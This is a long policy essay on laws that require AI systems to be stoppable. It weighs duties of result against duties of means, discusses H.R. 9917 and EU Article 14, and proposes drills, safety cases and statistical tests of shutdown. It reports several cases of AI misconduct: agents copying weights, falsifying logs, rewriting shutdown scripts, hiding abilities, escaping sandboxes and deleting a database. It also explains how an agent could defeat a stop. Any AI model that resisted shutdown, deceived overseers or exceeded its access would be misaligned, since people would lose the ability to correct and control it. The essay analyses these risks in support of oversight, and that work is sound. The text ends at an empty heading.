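An agent might also copy its own weights to a server that nobody knows about. Nobody could then end the process, stop the inference, revoke the access or cut the power, because nobody would know where to do it. People could only send the agent a message telling it to stop, if they had some way of reaching it, and it might not obey. In this case, meeting a legal duty to stop the agent depends on whether it accepts being stopped, which is the shutdown problem.

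### Where cooperation comes back in

Even if all five stops work, somebody has to use one in time. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, the simple case for an off switch assumes that people identify the dangerous activity in time, that it is confined to components they can reach, and that they can interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. The paper accepts that these conditions can hold, particularly for systems with clear boundaries and well-tested procedures. But a system's own behaviour can cause any of them to fail.

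A system may act before a stop order takes effect. According to an Axios report that Perez cites, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down its public model in June. If each of 1,200 agents took one action a minute, they would take 108,000 actions in that time. Even one action may be enough to cause serious harm. *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026) recounts that an agent deleted a software company's entire production database in April 2026. A stop switch used a minute later could not have helped.

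A graduated response, which both Lieu's article and his bill favour, adds to the delay. Restricting a system before shutting it down is sensible if the system doesn't react to the restriction, but if it does react, the restriction would in effect have served as a warning.

Making the switch faster can fix this only up to a point, and Perez's comparison with trains suggests a better approach. Regulators can't shorten a train's braking distance, so they set speed limits and minimum gaps between trains that make the brakes good enough. The equivalent for an agent is to limit what it can do before anyone needs to stop it, for instance by requiring a person's approval before it deletes data or moves money. As with a revoked password, the systems the agent connects to enforce the limit, so it doesn't need the agent's consent.

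A system may also mislead the people who would give the order, as OpenAI's agents could have done with the log entries they falsified. So a company that can cut off inference in a second may still depend on the agent's honesty to know that it should. Keeping records the agent can't edit can reduce that dependence, but removing it altogether is harder because monitors also read the agent's own account of its work.

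Resistance or deceit may not explain most missing stops, however. Perez had two language models from different companies code about 1,400 incidents of AI harm from a public database. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept for analysis, there was no stop. Where one had been possible, what was missing depended on the kind of system. For deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, people mostly had some practical means to intervene but no clear legal authority. For vehicles, robots and agentic systems, the technical means were mostly absent.

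These figures need some caution. A harm that somebody stopped early may never enter such a database, which would make stops look rarer than they are, and most of the incidents did not involve agents that could have resisted being stopped. But the figures give supporters of stop mandates a decent argument, because the agentic systems usually lacked the means of stopping them that a capability duty requires.

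Lawyers have most reason to notice the last of the three conditions, because the EU's clause requires a halt "in a safe state". Perez uses chemical plants to show why that is demanding. Stopping a plant abruptly can cause the release that the stop was meant to prevent, so the law requires trained operators to shut it down in sequence. Stopping an agent abruptly can also cause harm. Suppose an agent is halfway through moving a hospital's patient records to a new system, and the only list of which records it has moved is in its own working notes. Cutting the power would leave the hospital with two incomplete sets of records. A cooperative agent would finish the batch and hand over the list. A hospital that doesn't want to rely on the agent's cooperation has to keep the list itself.

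Ranking the stop above the task has the same requirement. Perez notes that the version by Alessio Benavoli and colleagues works only if "the surrounding infrastructure can handle the resulting transition to a safe state". It is often possible to stop an agent without its help, but stopping it safely takes more preparation.

### What the company owes if the system resists

If a company can't stop its AI system, whether it has broken the law depends on whether the stop duty is an obligation of result or of means. Suppose a company builds a good switch and has outsiders test it, but its agent gets past the switch through a flaw nobody knew about. The company has breached an obligation of result, because it could not stop its system, but it has probably met an obligation of means, because it did what a careful company would do.

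On the first reading, the law assumes nothing about the AI. It puts the risk of resistance on the company, much as a law might make a zoo pay whenever a tiger escapes. The government would not have to prove anything about the AI's preferences, and the company could not defend itself by showing that its model had behaved unexpectedly.

Perez gives a reason to prefer this reading for agents in particular. The law has long dealt with people who cheat, but on the assumption that machines are inert. When Volkswagen's diesel cars cheated in emissions tests, managers and engineers had arranged it, and courts could punish them. If an agent works out for itself how to defeat its switch, there may be nobody at fault, so a duty that depends on fault might not be breached, whereas an obligation of result can be breached without fault.

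Liability law in some American states seems to be moving the same way. Bhargava told TechTarget that the defence "We don't control the model" will fail in some states, for developers and deployers alike. She was talking about responsibility for harm, not stop duties. Still, a company that must answer for what its model does could hardly expect to be excused because the model would not stop.

Several scholars read the EU's Article 14 as imposing a demanding obligation. *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022), which examined the draft Act, called its requirement of effective oversight "a rather strong and non-negotiable position". *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) stresses that the person overseeing a system must be able to override it, and that their presence alone is not enough. It finds the same approach in the European Commission's draft guidelines on which systems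 count as high-risk, under which a company cannot take its system out of that class by placing a person between the system and the decision if that person can't actually overturn the output.

The same reasoning applies to the stop button. A button that the system can disable is like a supervisor who can't overrule anybody, so installing one would not satisfy a duty to make the system stoppable.

Article 14 could also be read as an obligation of means, since the measures only have to be "appropriate and proportionate". *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that an effective overseer needs both causal power over the system and enough knowledge to use it, and it points to the separate duty on deployers to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A provider can hardly guarantee a result that depends on staff whom another organisation hires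 and trains.

The duty is probably best read as having two parts. The provider must achieve a design that lets a competent overseer halt the system by pressing the button, but it owes only proper efforts on the rest. If an agent learned to disable its button in ordinary use, the provider would be in breach however careful it had been, but it would have a defence if this happened in circumstances that no proportionate design would have covered. No court has decided this, because the duty doesn't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

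The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives initially comes nearer to imposing an obligation of result, but it then weakens that obligation by giving the company 30 days to cure a technical defect, which works like an exception for systems that resist being stopped. During those 30 days, the public bears the risk that the duty was supposed to put on the company.

### Whether a fine is enough

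A law that imposes an obligation of result, meaning a duty to ensure that the system stops, does not assume that the system will accept being stopped. Such a duty is less useful for stopping the system, though it determines who pays after a catastrophe.

The threat of a fine can still influence a company in advance. At $20 million a day, the fine in H.R. 9917 would take a year's revenue in 25 days from a company with $500 million in revenue, the minimum the bill covers. But the incentive depends on how likely the company thinks it is to be fined. If it puts the chance of failing to carry out an emergency order at 1% a year, and expects a failure to last ten days, the expected fine is 0.01 × 10 × $20 million, or $2 million a year. The fine alone gives it no reason to spend more than that on a better switch. A company that expects its model to cooperate will put the chance lower and spend less.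 So even if the law assumes nothing about whether the system will cooperate, its effect depends on what the company assumes.

A company also can't pay a fine larger than its assets, and no sum can repair a disaster that kills thousands of people. For harms on that scale, the only purpose of a stop law is prevention, so the law fails whenever the stop fails, whatever it assumes about the agent. In this form, the objection applies to both kinds of obligation.

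Supporters of a strict duty have a good answer to part of this, which is that the duty can change what a company runs. A company that isn't confident it can stop an agent can keep it off the open internet, give it fewer permissions, or not run it at all. So it can comply even if no engineer can build a reliable stop into the agent. Taken far enough, though, a stop mandate becomes a ban. For example, it could rule out publishing downloadable weights, because no publisher could promise to stop every copy. A legislature may want a ban, but it ought to choose one openly. California's drafters avoided a ban by covering only the copies that a developer controlled.

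H.R. 9917 also lets the government act before a disaster. If the Secretary of Homeland Security believes that a company is "about to" violate the section, the Secretary may refer the matter to the Attorney General, who could ask a court for "appropriate relief". A court could presumably order the company to repair a switch that does not work, but the government would first need evidence from before the emergency that the switch does not work.

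An advantage of an obligation of means is that a regulator can check at any time whether a company has rehearsed its shutdown and kept a list of its agents' passwords, whereas a breach of an obligation of result may be discovered only when the stop fails. Thierer identifies the disadvantage. He expects a mandate to produce a "lowest common denominator" standard that companies meet and do not exceed, and "a sort of false baseline of safety". An example would be a company that has a certified stop button and an agent that can get round it.

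His alternative is that companies compete on safety, but what they publish shows little sign of competition on stopping. Perez compared the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with Microsoft's standard for responsible AI. He found that none treats the ability to interrupt a system as a design commitment or provides for halting a model already running. The companies have stopped models in practice, so they may be able to do more than the frameworks describe, but a legal minimum would displace little competition on stopping.

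### Laws written for today's systems

Another answer to the presupposition argument is that present systems rarely resist a clear order, so a law that relies on their cooperation does little harm. Thorstad's doubts about the evidence for resistance support this answer, but it isn't a good one because lawmakers rewrite statutes less often than companies release models. A later version of the 1893 rule on train brakes is still in force. Europe's stop clause will first bind providers more than three years after the EU adopted it, and by then they will be selling systems that nobody had tested when the drafters settled the wording.

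Regulators can move faster than legislatures, and H.R. 9917 would use this by requiring the Secretary to issue the rule on shutdown capability again every year. The yearly rule could probably specify that an ability to stop inference counts only if it works without the model's cooperation. The bill doesn't require the Secretary to do this, but it doesn't seem to forbid it either. However, the bill doesn't provide for the Secretary to change the definition of a covered incident, so ending the exclusion for structured tests would take another Act of Congress.

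Waiting for Congress to return to the subject would be risky. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring reports interest in both parties in frontier safety bills, including mandatory kill switches, but expects divided government to leave the bills' scope and timing uncertain.

The disagreement between Senators Kennedy and Paul in September was partly about this. A News reports that Kennedy rejected Paul's proposed study committee because he thought another study could mean more delay. Paul's caution does little harm if present systems accept being stopped and will continue to do so for some years, but it could do a lot if they are likely to change before a law can pass. Starting while systems are cooperative also lets companies build stops that don't rely on the agent, and rehearse using them, before they have an agent that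 would interfere with the rehearsal.

### What supporters and critics say

Most of the public argument over stop mandates is about who should hold the switch. Lieu complains that in June the government had to improvise with a trade instrument that gave it no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. ControlAI wants both governments and companies to hold switches, and suggests there could be an international one. Thierer calls a government switch over information systems "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". Klaassen and Frazier's questions also concern the people who would use the switch. All of these arguments would be just as strong if every AI system obeyed every order.

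Whether the switch would work gets less attention, and supporters tend to treat this as a matter of building the switch. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation asks for a "reliable" off switch without explaining what would make it reliable. Moran told Roll Call, in *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026), that stewardship means "making sure humans keep the capability to control the technology we build". "Keep" suggests that people have this capability now. They mostly do for agents on a company's own servers, though OpenAI's slow search for the last version of its model shows how much work control can take.

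Lieu's case for a kill switch is in tension with his warning about guardrails. In his August article he writes that a sandbox designed to contain a model failed to contain it, and that guardrails will get harder to build as models get smarter. He then compares the kill switch he wants to those on subways, power grids and jet skis, which don't try to escape. If smarter models will defeat better guardrails, they may also defeat a better switch.

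One answer is that stopping an agent is easier than containing it, because a sandbox has to withstand everything the agent tries for as long as it runs, while a stop at the inference servers has to work only once, from outside. But the stop still depends partly on the sandbox, since an agent that gets far enough out may reach the switch or the weights. Lieu's best comparison is to a stolen iPhone, which its owner can erase remotely without the thief's consent. The erasure works only if the phone connects to a network, so a thief can prevent it by keeping the phone offline.

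Critics come closer to the presupposition argument but don't quite make it. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), opens with a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its servers and locked out the people trying to stop it, then dismisses such scenarios as science fiction that makes for bad policy. FindLaw, a legal information site, doubts whether anyone could shut down an uncontrollable system that had already escaped its constraints. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* calls a legal kill switch without technical infrastructure behind it "a declaration rather than a control".

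None of these writers sets out the whole argument, from the legal requirement through the possibility of resistance to the conclusion that the law assumes what it should secure. Perez comes closest with his point about inert machines, but he concludes that lawmakers should require several stops outside the agent and prepare for those to fail too, not that stop laws are empty. The four-step version is best read as a reconstruction of a worry that many people express in a single sentence.

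### Where the argument holds

The argument that stop laws assume a cooperative AI fails when the law imposes an obligation of result and the agents run on the company's own machines, with weights that only the company holds. The company can stop inference whether or not the agent would accept being stopped, as long as it has kept the agent away from the controls. Many of the agents that companies now sell run this way. Read strictly, H.R. 9917's central duty is of this kind, so the argument is mostly wrong about the bill that prompted it.

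A stop duty depends on the system's cooperation if a company can meet it with a stop within the agent's reach, such as a message in the agent's instructions or a shutdown script on the agent's own computer. Article 14 could become such a duty if regulators accept any button that works in a demonstration, but not if they take Recital 73 seriously. Kennedy's bill, as he described it, would leave the matter open, because "kill switch" could mean a stop within the agent's reach or one outside it.

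It also holds for copies that no accountable person controls. No duty to stop those copies can work, whatever kind of obligation it is, so the law has to concentrate on keeping model weights from getting out. If the weights do get out, people will be relying on the AI's disposition to accept being stopped, which researchers cannot yet guarantee.

Harm that is fast or hidden falls between these cases. A company that can halt its agents at will still relies on them not to do something irreversible in the minutes before it notices, and not to conceal what they are doing. Approval requirements and records that the agent can't alter reduce this reliance considerably, but H.R. 9917 doesn't require them, and neither does Kennedy's bill as described.

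The boundary between these groups will move. An agent that can't reach the inference servers this year may be able to reach them in two years, even if the network and the law stay the same. A legislature could address much of the problem with one clause requiring the stop to work without relying on the system's response, though someone would then have to show that it does.

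## Drafting a duty to prove that a system can be stopped

A clause that requires a stop to work without the system's cooperation gives little assurance if the stop's first real trial is an emergency. A legislature could require the developer to show beforehand that the stop works, with evidence about either the stop path or shutdownability. Engineers can test a stop path by using it, but shutdownability is harder to establish because the evidence is how the model has behaved so far.

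### What developers already have to test and report

A general-purpose agent that falls outside the EU's stop-button clause may still fall under Article 55 of the same Act. That article covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, reduce the systemic risks they find and report serious incidents.

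Companies can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with Article 55. The Article does not mention shutdown, but the Code's safety and security chapter does. The chapter lists loss of control among four risks that signatories must assess, and defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It names resistance to changes in the model's goals as one possible source. Signatories therefore have to look for something close to shutdown resistance, but they have considerable freedom in choosing the tests.

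California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly requires developers to describe and report. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company circumvents oversight, and must tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. These incidents include a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, with or without injury, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If a customer's agent openly rewrote its shutdown script, as o3 did in Palisade's experiments, and injured nobody, the developer would probably have nothing to report. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but requires reports within 72 hours.

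Companies have a lot of freedom in how they write such frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses one process for the risks that California and the EU cover. The process applies to externally deployed models. It covers internal models only "in some cases", for risks from circumventing oversight.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* that Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits and that OpenAI has called for a similar federal framework. How much an audit reveals about shutdown depends on what the auditor checks the company against. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House as H.R. 9925 on July 23, the same day as the kill switch bill, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It would require a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending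 over three years to hire an auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own published framework. The auditor would catch a company that skipped shutdown tests it had promised, but not one that had never promised any.

The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also need a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether the framework was adequate and report at least every six months. The bill does not require this verifier to test for shutdown resistance, though it could choose to. The verifier's standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a model could meet it even if the verifier found that the model resists being stopped.

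The FRONTIER Act has stronger rules on reporting incidents. It drops California's condition that a loss of control must injure someone, although it never defines loss of control. It exempts a model's deception from reporting only in "an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior", while H.R. 9917 excludes everything that happens in structured testing. Agents that deceived their developer during a hacking test could therefore trigger a report under the FRONTIER Act, if the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

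The clearest duty to submit to testing is in S. 2938, a Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. The government would test the most powerful models before developers could put them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* adds that the Energy Department would have 90 days to set up the programme, that it would cover systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, and that fines would start at $1 million a day. The bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario includes a system that subverts shutdown mechanisms, but the department would still have to work out how to test for that.

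Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced the Stop Rogue AI Act on September 9, 2026. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), it would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards body, write guidelines for discovering, tracking and monitoring AI agents. The guidelines could help a company keep the inventory of agents it needs in order to stop them, but the bill, as its sponsors described it, would not require any developer to prove anything.

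### Forms of proof

| Form | What it shows | Who judges | Main cost | How it could become a formality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timed drill of the stop path | Whether people can stop the copies they know about, and how fast | Anyone who can watch | Interrupted service | The company rehearses on an idle system on a date it knows in advance |
| Developer's behavioural tests | How often the model interfered in the situations tested | The developer | Staff time and computing | The developer rewrites the instructions until the model complies |
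| Tests by an outside body | The same, in situations the developer did not choose | The outside body | Months of expert work and access to trade secrets | The developer picks the tester and limits what it sees or publishes |
| Safety case | Whether the whole argument for safety holds together | A regulator or its assessor | Senior staff time and delayed releases | The company fills in the same template each time |
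| Fresh showing after an update or incident | Whether the earlier evidence still applies | Whoever judged the original | The original cost again, perhaps several times a year | The company classes its updates as minor |

OpenAI says its Control Room system can stop further model output for research workloads within 35 seconds of an order, which a regulator could check by timing it. The control is built into the inference infrastructure, so it does not rely on the model or on each research project having its own shutdown mechanism.

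But a drill that starts with the order to stop leaves out the slowest part, which is noticing the problem and deciding to act. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes monitoring rules under which OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. At one action a minute each, 1,200 agents would take 700 actions in 35 seconds and 72,000 in an hour. A useful drill would begin with a planted sign of trouble and measure how long staff take to notice it and act.

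The drill would also end with a search for copies still running, since in July OpenAI needed nine days to find the last version of its research model. It would include a model ordered to defeat the stop if it can, because a drill with a model that doesn't resist shows only that the equipment works. If a model ordered to resist fails to get past the stop, that is evidence about the stop path that doesn't require guessing what the model would do unprompted. The evidence is weaker if the model can hide its abilities, as OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra can when told to.

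Behavioural tests are cheaper but easier to manipulate. Google DeepMind's researchers got full compliance from Gemini 2.5 Pro by improving the instructions. A developer could truthfully report only the final figure, but a regulator would learn almost nothing from it about how the model behaves under a customer's hastily written instructions. The developer should therefore have to report every version of the instructions it tried.

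A company's own tests do have some value, though. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after such tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and pushed ahead without asking permission, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. No law required this, and a company losing customers to a rival might decide differently on the same results.

Outside testers reduce that problem if the developer doesn't control them. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including the research organisation Apollo Research, which will have a team of six inside the company for four months. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will examine four claims:

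1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developers.
2. Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims come close to what a regulator would want to know about whether a system can be shut down. One of the four assessments takes 24 person-months, which gives a sense of the effort involved. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz thinks the assessors are good, but objects that they don't have the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

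### OpenAI's safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries. A safety case requires the company that knows the system best to explain why the system is safe enough, as *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends.

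*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four arguments a developer could make: that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls are strong enough to prevent one, that the system is trustworthy even though it could cause one, and that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Under a stop duty, a developer who relies on controls has to show that the model cannot defeat the stop path, while one who relies on trustworthiness has to show that the model is shutdownable, which nobody yet knows how to do convincingly. Relying on AI advisers would be awkward because, in experiments, models have falsified reports to protect other models from shutdown.

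OpenAI published guidelines of this kind, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, on September 28, 2026. It argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. It calls these safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

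The documentation would cover how training discourages bad behaviour, how the company contains the model and how it monitors it. Bu Shuqing describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Someone from another team writes a dissent that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team has to answer it. A research head, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If a new finding, such as a security flaw, might undermine the case, a plan to pause every affected run takes effect. A run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. That last rule is a good one for a legislature to copy, because it makes stopping the default when people are slow or absent.

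The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of a finished model, inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI has since gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) describes safety cases as already in place and says a model needs a safety review before each new stage. OpenAI admits that these requirements slow its releases.

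Everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, however. The company's auditors would get enough access to check the case but would not decide whether the run goes ahead. A law could keep the dissent and the automatic pause but give the decision to someone outside the company. Mowshowitz praises the guidelines as far better than current practice, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if the safeguards blocked it. This is clearly right for shutdown, because a blocked attempt to disable a switch still shows that the model tries to disable it.

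A safety case also goes out of date. GPT-6.1 Astra was a candidate for release less than a month after GPT-6 Astra, so a verifier who reports every six months could fall several versions behind. The FRONTIER Act would let the government order an extra assessment after a critical incident or a substantial modification, and the verifier would have seven days to report if new information invalidated an earlier finding. A new safety case might have helped in July, when OpenAI repaired a server and resumed its tests, and new agents soon found another way onto the internet.

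### A model clause

A short clause that combined these forms could read:

> (1) This section covers any AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and any other model that the regulator designates because of what it can do. (2) The developer must file a stopping case before a covered model first uses tools, including in training, and must update the case before release. (3) The case must show that the developer can, within ten minutes, end inference by every version of the model on machines the developer controls and revoke the access it has given to agents that run the model, even if the model tries to prevent this. (4) The updated case must include every test the developer has run of whether the model interferes with shutdown, with the instructions given to the model. (5) An assessor whom the regulator selects must observe an unannounced drill and may run its own tests.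 The regulator must accept or reject the case within 30 days and publish its reasons. (6) A case lapses after a year, after a substantial modification, or if, outside a test, a stop fails or the model interferes with one. (7) Without an accepted case, the developer may run the model only without tools, or in isolated tests needed to prepare a new case.

**Threshold.** Developers can count computing operations before training starts, so a threshold based on computing lets everybody know in advance who is covered. But the number of operations is a poor guide to what a model can do, and developers keep getting more ability from the same amount of computing. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it, so a smaller model that proved good at evading its operators would not be covered. The power to designate models is meant to close that gap.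 In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), writing as OpenAI's head of global affairs, asks for mandatory national rules based on capability. A threshold based only on capability would require developers to test their own models before anyone knew whether the testing law applied.

The clause applies to companies regardless of revenue, because a small company's agent can also get past its switch. The drawback is that a small company would bear the same fixed costs as OpenAI. A legislature concerned about this could pay for the assessor with a levy on the largest developers.

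**Standard of proof.** The clause requires developers to demonstrate that the stop path works, but only to disclose the model's disposition toward being stopped. A developer can show that an outside order ends inference, but not that a model will never try to interfere. Even for modest claims about the model's behavior, the number of tests needed grows quickly as the claim gets stronger. If the clause required proof that a model won't interfere, companies would either fail to provide it or learn to write persuasive documents instead.

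The most important words are "even if the model tries to prevent it", because they stop a developer from citing the model's good record as a reason to accept a weak switch. A duty based on effort would lose this protection. Before the vote on California's SB 1047, its sponsors replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" with a duty to take "reasonable care", which shifted the focus from whether the safeguards would work to whether the company had behaved sensibly.

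The ten-minute figure is a guess. OpenAI's 35-second figure applies to research workloads, and Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to withdraw a public product in June. A regulator would have to set the figure after watching some drills, and might want a shorter one for models that can move money or delete data.

**Independence.** Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would hire its verifier from a list of licensed organisations. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had passed turned out to be unsafe, unless it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This gives verifiers a reason to be strict, but they would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they had committed wilful misconduct, and they would still compete for developers' business. Having the regulator choose the verifier would remove that competition, but the regulator would need enough technical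 staff to choose well.

The model clause bars a company that fails from letting its model use tools, which are what make an uncooperative model dangerous, but allows it to go on studying the model and fixing the stop. OpenAI's blueprint would make federal evaluation mandatory, but evaluators could only recommend changes, not block a release. The FRONTIER Act's verification rules are not much tougher. They fine a developer for refusing access or failing to file reports, but a developer that openly rejected the verifier's advice would mainly face an unfavourable published opinion, unless the risk was imminent enough for an emergency order.

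If the system interfered with a test, that would not invalidate the developer's case, because developers who lost their permission whenever a test went badly would run gentler tests. The developer would have to disclose the interference, and the assessor could then design the drill around it.

### Objections to the clause

There is no accepted test for whether an AI system can be stopped, and a recent proposal from OpenAI shows how unsettled the methods are. It would have developers show that their safeguards are adequate at successive capability thresholds, starting with how well people can monitor a model. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary on ai-today.org, the proposal leaves open both the threshold and how a developer would pass.

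Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a newsletter essay by a former White House staff member who says he does not speak for OpenAI, describes how the US government began approving models in 2026 without a published standard. Officials did not know what would satisfy them, so he expected them to refuse every request.

This objection is strong against a duty to prove shutdownability but much weaker against a duty to prove that the stop path works. An assessor can check whether inference ended within ten minutes without any new science, though judging whether a capable model could have prevented the stop takes more skill. The 30-day limit and the published reasons are meant to address the essay's complaint, since companies could learn from each decision what the regulator accepts. They might not be enough, because an unsure regulator could still reject every case on the thirtieth day.

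A related worry is that a strict standard amounts to a ban, which one current bill openly proposes. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on September 23, 2026, would permanently prohibit artificial superintelligence. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the prohibition would reach systems with dangerous capabilities "such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands". Read literally, that could cover models already on sale, since several got past a shutdown script in Palisade's experiments. A regulator would have to decide whether defeating a flimsy script counts as subverting a shutdown command.

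The model clause is less severe, because a model that would resist a stop can still qualify if it has no way to succeed. Its hardest effect would be on open weights, although publishing them would not breach the duty, which covers only machines the developer controls. The FRONTIER Act treats the release of weights as a substantial modification. If the clause used the same definition, a developer would have to renew its case before publishing, but the renewed case would not cover the copies that other people run.

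A weak standard can also do harm by giving people a certificate to rely on. Suppose a hospital buys an agent whose developer has an accepted case. The hospital may conclude that the agent is safe to leave alone with patient records, although the case shows only that the developer can cut off the model within ten minutes. An agent can delete a database in less time. The published decision should state what the developer demonstrated and which harms could happen before a stop takes effect, in words that a buyer without technical training would understand.

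The clause could also become less effective over time. Drills may become predictable, assessors may take jobs at the companies they assess, and developers may learn to describe large updates as small ones. Unannounced drills and a public record of failures would slow this down. A regulator could also track the results and make the drills harder if several years passed without a failure even though models kept improving.

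## Judging the evidence a developer offers

A developer who says "our agent stops when told to" could mean that the stop mechanism works or that the model is inclined to comply, and an auditor needs different evidence for each claim.

### What to measure in a drill

An auditor who watches a drill of the stop mechanism can measure how long the halt took, what share of the running copies it reached, and how much work continued afterwards.

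The time taken to stop a system depends on when the measurement starts. OpenAI says the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face attack emerged in its research environment more than two months before the attack, so the auditor should record separately when the first sign of trouble appeared, when someone gave the order to stop and when the system halted.

The share of copies stopped is harder to measure, because the company's list of agents may be incomplete. To estimate it, the assessor can start some extra agents without telling the company, in places where unlisted agents might end up, and count how many the company finds. If it finds 40 out of 50, it would probably miss about one in five real unlisted agents.

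To measure the work left running, the assessor needs a record of what the agents had started before the drill, such as scheduled jobs, tasks passed to other agents and logins to outside services. An hour after the halt, the assessor checks each item again.

Shutdown drills are the strongest evidence available because their results don't depend on the model's choices. A model may recognise a drill, but that can't affect whether an outside order shuts down its servers. The exception is a drill that tells the model to try to defeat the stop, since the model may hide its abilities. Human specialists can reduce this problem by trying to defeat the stop themselves, with the same access the model has.

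Real stops are useful evidence too. After the July incident, OpenAI kept a significant number of its Astra workloads paused until they met new security requirements. That shows it can halt a lot of its own work, but because OpenAI chose the moment, it shows little about how quickly the company could do so in an emergency.

### What a clean test result is worth

Suppose a developer orders its agent to stop in 300 test runs and the agent stops every time. If the agent actually resisted 1% of the time, the chance of 300 clean runs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The 300 runs therefore support, at 95% confidence, a resistance rate below about 1%. The general rule for *n* clean runs is:

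highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A developer needs about 3,000 clean runs to support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.1%, and about three million to support a claim of less than one in a million.

Even a low rate of resistance can mean many failures. If people interrupted a million runs a day and the agent resisted 0.1% of the time, it would resist 1,000 times a day. The rate covers only runs that someone tries to stop, so an auditor needs to know how often people interrupt the agent as well as how often they use it.

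*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that for any limit on the number of tests, there is a rate of harm below which a clean result is not informative evidence of safety. For example, a system that resists being stopped once in 100,000 tests would pass 10,000 tests without a failure about 90% of the time. A developer that can run only 10,000 tests therefore can't use them to show that its system resists less often than that.

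The formula is also valid only if the runs are independent of one another, and published results often don't meet that condition. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that one OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, while an Anthropic figure counted tasks with 30 attempts at each. Suppose a developer runs ten scenarios 300 times each, and the model always behaves the same way in a given scenario. The developer has 3,000 clean runs but only ten independent observations, which would be consistent with resistance in up to 26% of scenarios. The paper also notes that a 0% reported without the number of runs may have been rounded down.

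A developer can also keep testing until the result looks good. A model that resists 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of showing no resistance in a batch of 300 runs, but if the developer runs twenty batches, the chance that at least one shows no resistance is about 63%. The auditor should therefore ask for the results of every batch and for a plan, written before testing began, for when testing would end.

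*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a method for deciding when to stop testing. The developer chooses an acceptable probability that the next run will produce a kind of failure not seen before, and the method limits the risk of stopping before the actual probability has fallen to that level. The guarantee holds only for situations drawn from the same mix as the tests.

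### When tests don't resemble real use

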